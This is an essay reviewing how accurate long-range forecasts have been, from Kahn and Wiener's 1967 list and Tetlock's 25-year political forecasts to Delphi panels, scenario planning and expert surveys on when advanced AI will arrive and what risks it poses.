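In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial experience independently rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 a wrong prediction, and 5 one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

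This test is strict enough that a forecast fails if seven judges give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, because the average is then 2.125. The judges agreed most about specific forecasts, such as satellites that broadcast directly to people's homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright notes that computing and communication had been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967 and continued to do so, and he advises forecasters to look for such sustained trends. The advice is sensible, but it is hard to tell in advance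 which trends will last. Airliners had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, but today's airliners are no faster than the ones flying then.

Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better than 45%. Muehlhauser, who examined Albright's results for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, infers their confidence from their wording. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means chances of 17% to 83%. If they thought all 100 main forecasts were likelier than these, they gave each a chance above 83% and should have expected at least 83 to come true. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which they agreed with about nine tenths of the forecasts and gave those a chance of 65% to 90%. Even then, they should have expected nearly 60 successes. Albright's strict standard for counting a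 forecast as correct may account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Soldiers, novelists and futurists

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, which fits Albright's result for computers. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which plans research over similar periods, so they had some interest in finding such forecasts useful.

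In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions from those decades with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on track to do so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and technical experts did barely better than anyone else.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people are hopeless at foreseeing such things. To test this, Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, had a small company, Arb Research, score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fame came from their stories and didn't depend on their predictions having been right. Arb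 searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

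Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive because many of the correct predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read books, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, getting one right and 16 wrong among his hardest predictions. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones, which makes them a weak test of timing.

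The programmer Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, marked their predictions strictly, and found few of them accurate. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%, and several others had written too vaguely, or about dates too far off, for him to score. Luu thinks they failed mainly because they applied one big idea to subjects they barely knew. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. In the United States, it was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year.

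Luu contrasts them with people who knew their subject in detail, such as Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s, whose picture of the internet's future was largely right. But he admits that he picked these people from memory because they had done well, so the comparison can't show how many people with equally detailed knowledge were wrong. One of his own examples, Steve Ballmer, also of Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

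### Why the scores differ

Judges can disagree widely about the same predictions. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his were correct, but when Luu checked a list that an admirer had cited in support of this figure, he got 7%. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of the individual ratings, 12% were "true". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found only three whose average was closest to "true". His method is harsh, since a prediction that three raters call true and one calls false has an average of 2, or "weakly true".

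Luu also thinks Karnofsky was too generous in leaving out near misses instead of counting them as wrong. As the last column of the table shows, counting all the ambiguous cases as wrong lowers the writers' scores by three to nine percentage points, which leaves them far above Luu's futurists. Luu's more serious complaint is that Arb gave credit for statements that predicted nothing. For example, it marked as correct a passage in which Asimov only asked whether computers would make sport less interesting. But Arb may also have marked some correct predictions as wrong. It marked as incorrect Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, although Yuri Gagarin went into orbit 12 years later. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post disputed that marking.

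The choice of forecasters also affects the results. People can become well-known futurists by making bold claims, which are more likely to be wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect score in Luu's review because he mostly bet against other people's unlikely predictions. His score does not show that he could have foreseen the smartphone. Hit rates mean little without a measure of how hard the predictions were, and Arb's difficulty ratings come from people who already knew the outcomes.

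Scoring is also slow, which limits the number of forecasters anyone can check. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. It found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found and gave seven of those 10 the same score as Arb. The model's scores were generally harsher, so Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring them closer to Arb's. That makes the two sets of scores easier to compare, but it also makes the model reproduce any leniency in Arb's scoring.

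### What old forecasts can teach

Problems of this kind led Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, to conclude that people can learn little from past exercises. He had hoped for more, and had commissioned Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, to check at least 400 old forecasts and analyse which methods, subjects and time frames gave the best results. He found the outcome hard to learn from. He gives seven reasons why the past record is so uninformative:

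1. **The wording is often vague.** A forecast from 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.
2. **The facts can be hard to find.** A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but Mullins's sources had figures only for other years.
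3. **Forecasters rarely give probabilities.** Someone who is right half the time has judged well if she was 50% confident, and badly if she was 90% confident.
4. **There is usually no baseline,** such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extrapolation of the trend.
5. **Forecasters had little reason to be accurate,** because nobody planned to check.
6. **The studies can't show what caused success,** since they did not assign methods to forecasters at random.
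7. **Past forecasts may not resemble the ones people need now.** Open Philanthropy forecasts the results of grants, for which there is often no record of similar cases.

The wording problem is worse than Muehlhauser's examples suggest, because one of the forecasts he lists as suitably precise is ambiguous. It was a 1977 forecast that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. That was right if it referred to new cars, which averaged about 28 that year, but wrong if it referred to all cars on the road, which averaged only about 22.

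His argument works best against using a hit rate to show that forecasters are good or bad in general. Comparisons within one list are more informative. Kahn and Wiener wrote all the forecasts on their list, and the same eight judges marked them, so generous marking or the choice of forecasters can't easily explain why the computing forecasts did so much better, though those forecasts may have been easier.

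For economic statistics, researchers can avoid several of the problems by running simple models on the data available at some past date and comparing the forecasts with what happened. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* reports such tests for many countries at horizons of up to 50 years. Each model gave a range that should contain the actual result 68% of the time. For economic growth, inflation and productivity, several models came close to that rate in the median country, though results varied considerably between countries. These results show that forecasters can sometimes state their uncertainty correctly decades ahead, although a well-calibrated range may still be too wide to be useful. They apply only to quantities with a long statistical record.

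### Experts' forecasts over 25 years

In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Tetlock already had data that could test this. In 1988 and 1997, he had asked specialists and other well-informed people for probability forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

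The forecasters estimated how likely it was that each candidate on a list, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change or that regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance. They left out countries such as Iceland because including them would have made the task too easy.

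They scored each forecast with the Brier score. If *f* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

$$(f-x)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The table compares the average scores with the score of a constant forecast, which gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the constant forecast takes some skill.

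| | Average Brier score | Constant forecast | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders: specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders: others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Nuclear specialists did much better than the others, but border specialists had no advantage. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy as the chance that forecasters would give a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing would score 50%. Nuclear specialists' accuracy barely declined, from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while the others' fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

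The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when a subject has regular causes that are hard for outsiders to see. A country needs particular technology and leaders who want the bomb, and specialists know how to look for both, whereas borders change for many local reasons. The political scientist Etel Solingen proposed that the generalists had expected that any country with hostile neighbours and enough money would build a bomb. The figures partly support her. Over 25 years, the generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of getting the bomb, and the specialists gave it 6%. The specialists gave higher chances than the generalists to India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did test weapons (71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54%).

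All of the successes come from these three countries, so the evidence is thinner than the statistics suggest. Tetlock and colleagues tested the specialists' advantage on 126 combinations of candidate, year of forecast and horizon, but these came from only 23 candidates, and Pakistan appears six times. According to the follow-up, a government acting whenever specialists put the five-year chance at 30% or more would have caught 82% of the cases. But only Pakistan, in 1998, tested a weapon within five years of a forecast. The 1997 group had 11 nuclear specialists, so the 82% almost certainly means that nine of them gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

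The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and it didn't. Tetlock and colleagues regard that outcome as a close call and say that if every question had been as hard as the one about Iran, expertise would have been worth almost nothing.

The study deals well with the first four problems on Muehlhauser's list. The questions were fairly precise, the answers are public, and the forecasters gave probabilities that the researchers could compare with a baseline. However, the probabilities were coarse, because forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round very small chances down to zero, and 65% of all their answers were zero. The study does less to solve the other three problems. The forecasters were anonymous and spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. Expertise was not randomly assigned, so other differences between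 the groups could explain the results. Skill at judging which countries will build a known weapon may also not carry over to forecasting technologies that nobody has invented yet.

The study therefore shows that some people can forecast some things in politics 25 years ahead. It doesn't give an overall accuracy figure for long-range forecasts, because accuracy depended so heavily on the subject.

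### Experiments on Delphi since 1975

Sackman had wanted organisations to stop using Delphi until someone tested it properly. Researchers kept testing it, and in 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked freely, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. If Delphi made no difference, a result at least as good as 12 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time, although researchers may have been more likely to publish successes. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured ways of running a group.

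In 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong compared four methods by having 227 participants estimate percentages for ten factual questions. The participants worked in meetings, Delphi panels, prediction markets or groups that combined private answers with discussion. Overall accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the four methods. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and about as accurate on the other eight. It was also more accurate than a simple average of separate answers.

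This is better evidence than Dalkey had, and it also suggests that Delphi gives a modest improvement. But most of these experiments, like Dalkey's, used students and either questions with known answers or short-range forecasts, so they don't show how well a panel can predict the date of an invention thirty years away.

### How detail makes a future seem more likely

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be likelier than one of them alone. This can't be right, because

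$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\le P(A)$$

The effect was large among Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, who gave a break in relations between the superpowers an average chance of 0.14%, but 0.47% when the question added an invasion of Poland before the break. In another test, students thought it likelier that a California earthquake would cause a flood that drowned more than a thousand people than that a flood would drown that many anywhere in North America.

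Scenarios add details in just this way. In the harbour city's scenario, the sea rises fast, insurers leave, the port moves and the richer households follow. Suppose the planners give the fast rise a 50% chance, and then, if everything before it has happened, 60% for the insurers leaving, 50% for the port moving and 70% for the households following (the figures are invented). The chance of the whole story is

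$$0.5\times0.6\times0.5\times0.7=0.105$$

Every step is at least as likely as not, yet the story has only about one chance in ten.

Fewer people commit the conjunction fallacy when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of a group of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, only 25% made the mistake. Planners could ask how many of 100 cities like theirs would go through the whole sequence of events.

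### What scenarios do to experts' judgement

Writing several scenarios can make people overestimate the probability of each one. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes exercises in which people estimated the chances of different political futures, such as Canada holding together or Quebec leaving, and then imagined in detail how each might come about. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. Tetlock found that this affected "foxes", who draw on many ideas, more than people with one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but they also find it easier to imagine how each future could happen.

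Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 70% chance of holding together and a 30% chance of breaking up (again, these figures are invented). After the exercise, she says 65% and 50%, which add up to 115%. If she scales them down to total 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 43%, which is 13 points higher than her first estimate, even though the exercise gave her no new evidence. It might have reminded her of something relevant, but the impossible total suggests that vividness caused at least part of the increase.

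Other experiments found benefits. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This should reduce overconfidence, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. For example, the true value might fall inside someone's "90%" ranges only half the time. But widening ranges that are already wide enough would make forecasts worse, so researchers also need to check the ranges against the true answers. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that reading scenarios could make people more confident in their forecasts even while conflicting scenarios led them to give wider ranges.

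In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested a different bias, the framing effect, in an experiment with about 250 management students. People often choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a gain or a loss, such as saving 200 of 600 jobs or losing 400. The effect was weaker among students who had used scenario planning, perhaps because considering several futures led them to describe the problem to themselves in more than one way.

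Studies of professionals are more relevant to real planning than studies of students, who have little to lose from a bad choice. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport professionals to judge long-range investments before and after using scenarios. The scenarios had no consistent effect on their confidence. However, an investment's value in a particular scenario influenced their view of it, and those who used several scenarios moved towards more flexible investments. The experiment did not show whether these choices would have turned out well.

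Scenarios therefore seem more useful for changing which options people consider than for judging which future is likely. An organiser could reduce the risk of inflated probabilities by asking participants for estimates before and after the exercise and requiring each set to add up to 100%.

### Do organisations that use foresight do better?

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum followed large companies from 2008 to 2015 to test whether foresight benefits companies over many years, which experiments on single decisions can't show. In 2008, they assessed how developed each company's foresight practices were and how much foresight it needed, given how fast and unpredictably its industry was changing. They called companies whose practices matched their needs "vigilant". By 2015, these companies were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200% more than the average.

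An advantage of this design is that the foresight ratings date from 2008, so the results of 2015 could not have influenced them. Managers who rate their foresight after a good decade may overrate it. The study also distinguishes between having a foresight department and needing one, since a company in a stable industry can waste money watching for changes that never come.

It still can't show that foresight caused the better results, because well-run companies may be likelier both to practise foresight and to make money. Take 200 companies, half of them well run, and suppose that foresight has no effect at all. Sixty per cent of the well-run companies beat their industry's average, and so do 20% of the others. If 80 of the well-run companies and 20 of the others practise foresight, the share of foresight users that beat the average is

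$$\frac{80\times0.6+20\times0.2}{100}=52\%$$

while for the companies without foresight it is 28%. A researcher who didn't know which companies were well run would see foresight users succeed nearly twice as often.

Researchers can adjust for size, industry and past profits, but good management, which would lead a company to think ahead, is hard to measure. Luck also matters in a sample of fewer than a hundred companies over a single period. A severe financial crisis began in 2008, and companies that entered it with more cash could both keep their foresight staff and buy struggling rivals.

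## 2012 to the present: asking experts when advanced AI will arrive

Tetlock could score his forecasts of nuclear weapons because 25 years had passed. Nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, because most researchers agree that it doesn't exist. Researchers can still look for signs that forecasters know something, for example by checking whether experts agree with one another, whether experts differ from laypeople, and whether the answers depend on the wording of the question.

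### Ninety-five published predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined predictions about AI published since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions, of which 95 said when AI would reach roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, or the median expert's year for a group prediction. Some predictions were ambiguous. A forecaster who wrote in 2000 that AI would arrive "within thirty years" might have meant 2030, or any year up to then, which has a midpoint of 2015.

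They expected the dates to be poor, because people develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and AI forecasters never do. The predicted dates often differed from one another by 50 years. They concluded that expertise had no detectable benefit. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They also tested and rejected a joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

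The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the date. In that column, the label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, while experts who used a model were counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' occupations.

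| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, though Armstrong warned that each contained very few predictions. The table can't show which group is more accurate. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, so the AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

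The similarity between failed predictions and the rest is weaker evidence than it looks. By 2012, a prediction made in 1985 could have failed only if its date was less than 27 years away, so the failures had to be mostly short-range. The clustering around twenty years is more convincing because it appeared in three of Armstrong's four new groups. Still, a forecaster who always predicts AGI in twenty years will eventually be right. Predictions of this kind made in 2010 gave dates of 2026–2035, and many people now expect AGI in that period.

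*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim that expert judgement about AI dates is poor, two years before Grace published the correction. The wide variation in the dates is a better reason to believe the claim. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that when dates differ by a century, many must be wrong, but the whole set may still contain information.

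### The AI Impacts surveys

Published predictions come from people who want to make them, but a survey can also reach people who don't. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, unlike several public forecasters of that period. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count the whole survey as one prediction.

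Later surveys also asked people who might never have published a date. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, by some date between 2040 and 2050.

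AI Impacts uses the same term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for a higher standard. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." It has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times.

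| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts calculates these dates by converting each person's answers into a probability for every year, averaging the probabilities, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. The dates aren't the median respondent's answers. If one researcher is 90% sure of HLMI by 2040 and another gives it a 10% chance, the group's date is 2040, though neither researcher thinks the chance of HLMI by then is 50%.

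The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) put it at 2059, two years earlier than in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, gives 2060 for the same 2022 data. By October 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the date had moved to 2047. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues and the earlier surveys on two, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. But the different mix of researchers probably doesn't explain most of the 13-year change, because other kinds of forecast also moved earlier.

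Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues regard this agreement as a stronger signal. But the methods are less independent than they seem, because the people using them had all seen the same chatbots. If ChatGPT misled AI researchers about how close HLMI was, it probably misled other forecasters too.

All three revisions so far have moved the date earlier, but this is only a weak reason to think that 2042 is too late or that the next survey will give an even earlier date. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next, so a run of revisions in one direction can suggest a bias. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

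AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts had written to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at the six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues. Some of these researchers have seen unreleased systems, though they also have a financial interest in believing their work will succeed.

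The answers were 21 months old when they were published. The length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, reportedly doubles every four to seven months, so it would have grown between 8-fold and 38-fold in that time. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what researchers think now, though it is a good record of what they thought at the end of 2024.

### How the wording changes the date

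The last column of the table should worry anyone who quotes the column before it. An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so for any year *t*

$$P(\text{every occupation automatable by }t)\ \ge\ P(\text{HLMI by }t)$$

The date for occupations therefore can't be later than the date for HLMI. Yet in 2024 the researchers put it 56 years later, and in 2022 they put it about a century later.

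The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the respondents really expected people to have machines that were better at everything and then not use them for generations. The survey asked when machines would be able to do each occupation, regardless of whether any employer would use them, so its answers don't fit Sarma and colleagues' explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

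The gap may arise partly because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, so the two dates needn't come from the same people. Respondents may also have pictured different things. AI Impacts asked about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all of them. Someone who has just imagined a robot operating on a patient may see obstacles that don't occur to someone thinking about "every task". Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and framing contribute.

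Each answer is plausible on its own, but the two are inconsistent, as in the conjunction fallacy. The HLMI date is better known, but choosing it for that reason doesn't resolve the inconsistency. On this evidence, the researchers' 50% date could be anywhere from 2042 to 2098.

The form of the question also affects the answers, even when the definition stays the same. In one version, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls fixed probabilities, respondents name the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the other, they say how likely it is within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. Someone might name 2045 as the 50% year but answer 30% when asked directly about 2045 (the figures are invented). Asking about fixed years tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts the date by 10 to 15 years, about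 as much as the HLMI date moved after ChatGPT. Researchers can still measure that move because each survey used the same mixture of questions. But the framing effect makes the date itself uncertain by at least that much.

Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Together, 66% thought AGI existed or would exist within five years. But 52.4% also said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so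 at least 18% of respondents must be in both groups. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or they may not have compared the two answers. The poll shows why a date for AGI is meaningless without a definition, though it is small and nobody knows how representative it is.

### Delphi studies of AI

In a one-off survey, researchers answer alone, so one who thinks robotics will delay automation until 2100 can't learn why a colleague disagrees. In a Delphi study she would see the colleague's reasons, but any agreement after that feedback is less informative. Surveys are therefore better for measuring how widely a profession disagrees, and Delphi studies are better for learning the reasons for the disagreement.

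Delphi studies of AI have looked more at its effects and control than at when it will arrive. Ido Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 of them in 2025. A better-known example is the Millennium Project's study of how to govern the transition to AGI. The project first asked 55 experts from several countries 22 questions, then used their answers to draft possible rules and institutions for a larger international panel to rate.

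The larger panel used a real-time Delphi, a version that Theodore Gordon, co-author of the 1964 study, later helped develop. Participants log in to a website, see the group's current results and comments, and can change their answers until the study closes, so there are no separate rounds. This saves the organisers months and might have kept more of the 1964 panel from dropping out. However, people who answer early see less of the discussion unless they come back. A study like this can show which rules a panel supports and which objections it takes seriously, but it can't show that a rule would work. The panel's ratings are also partly value judgements.

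For a larger study in late 2025, the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and asked them for probabilities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes three anonymous rounds of questions about 24 kinds of risk. The panel gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Some hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion, so this threshold is much lower than human extinction.

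The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies would adopt reasonable, cost-effective precautions. Only five risks then stayed above 10%, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. Asking twice improved on the 1964 study, which asked twice only about weapons. Policymakers can act on the difference between the two ratings, although it reflects the panel's opinion of the precautions rather than a test of them.

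GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the release that announced the study, warns against combining the probabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 0.85$$

But a single cyberattack might count under several headings. If all 18 headings described the same event, the overall chance would be only 10%. The panel's answers are consistent with either result.

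The rounds don't seem to have pushed the experts into agreement, so Sackman's criticism that Delphi produces artificial consensus applies little here, at least for this question. When asked for their top three concerns, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If they had all picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of the lists.

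### Language models on the panel

In 2025, Yuri Calleo and Francesco Pilla proposed a "Real-Time AI Delphi", which brings language models into the Delphi process. A model could help by summarising hundreds of comments or suggesting an argument that nobody has made. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which people forecast 23% more accurately with a language model as an assistant, without their forecasts becoming more alike. That research used short-range questions, so the benefit may not extend to forecasts of events decades away.

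Using language models as panellists is much riskier. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The AI researchers who answered in 2023 had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed with one another even more closely than older ones.

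Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys, and the choices developers made in aligning them. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If Kauk is right, the answers from 241 models represent far fewer than 241 independent opinions, and some of those opinions come from researchers whom the surveys already counted.

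Suppose seven researchers on a Delphi panel put the risk at 0, 1, 3, 5, 15, 40 and 70%. The median is 5% and the interquartile range is 1% to 40%. The organisers then add eight models whose answers range from 8% to 12%. The median doubles to 10% and the interquartile range shrinks to 5% to 12%, though no researcher has changed her mind. The researchers would see this apparent consensus in the next round and might move towards it. Organisers can avoid this by using models to find arguments and leaving the models' estimates out of the group's results.

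### A panel that answers again and again

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys several hundred experts over three years. They include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in AI companies. The institute also questions experienced forecasters and members of the public, and measures their accuracy as results come in, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

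Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. AI Impacts can't do this by comparing its 2022 and 2023 averages. The panel also answers precise questions about the next few years. Portfolio reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts, and the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

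In April and May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expected date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

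The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it is conditional. For a forecaster who holds both of the experts' medians, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.8\times0.5=0.4$$

so she thinks it more likely than not that AGI won't exist by then. Her unconditional even-odds date comes when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, some time after 2050. A headline that "experts expect AGI in 2050" makes her sound more confident than she is. The calculation is only a guide to the panel, because the expert with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other.

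### What near-term misses show about 2050

The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters also underestimated progress in a tournament it ran in 2022. The median expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores in July 2025.

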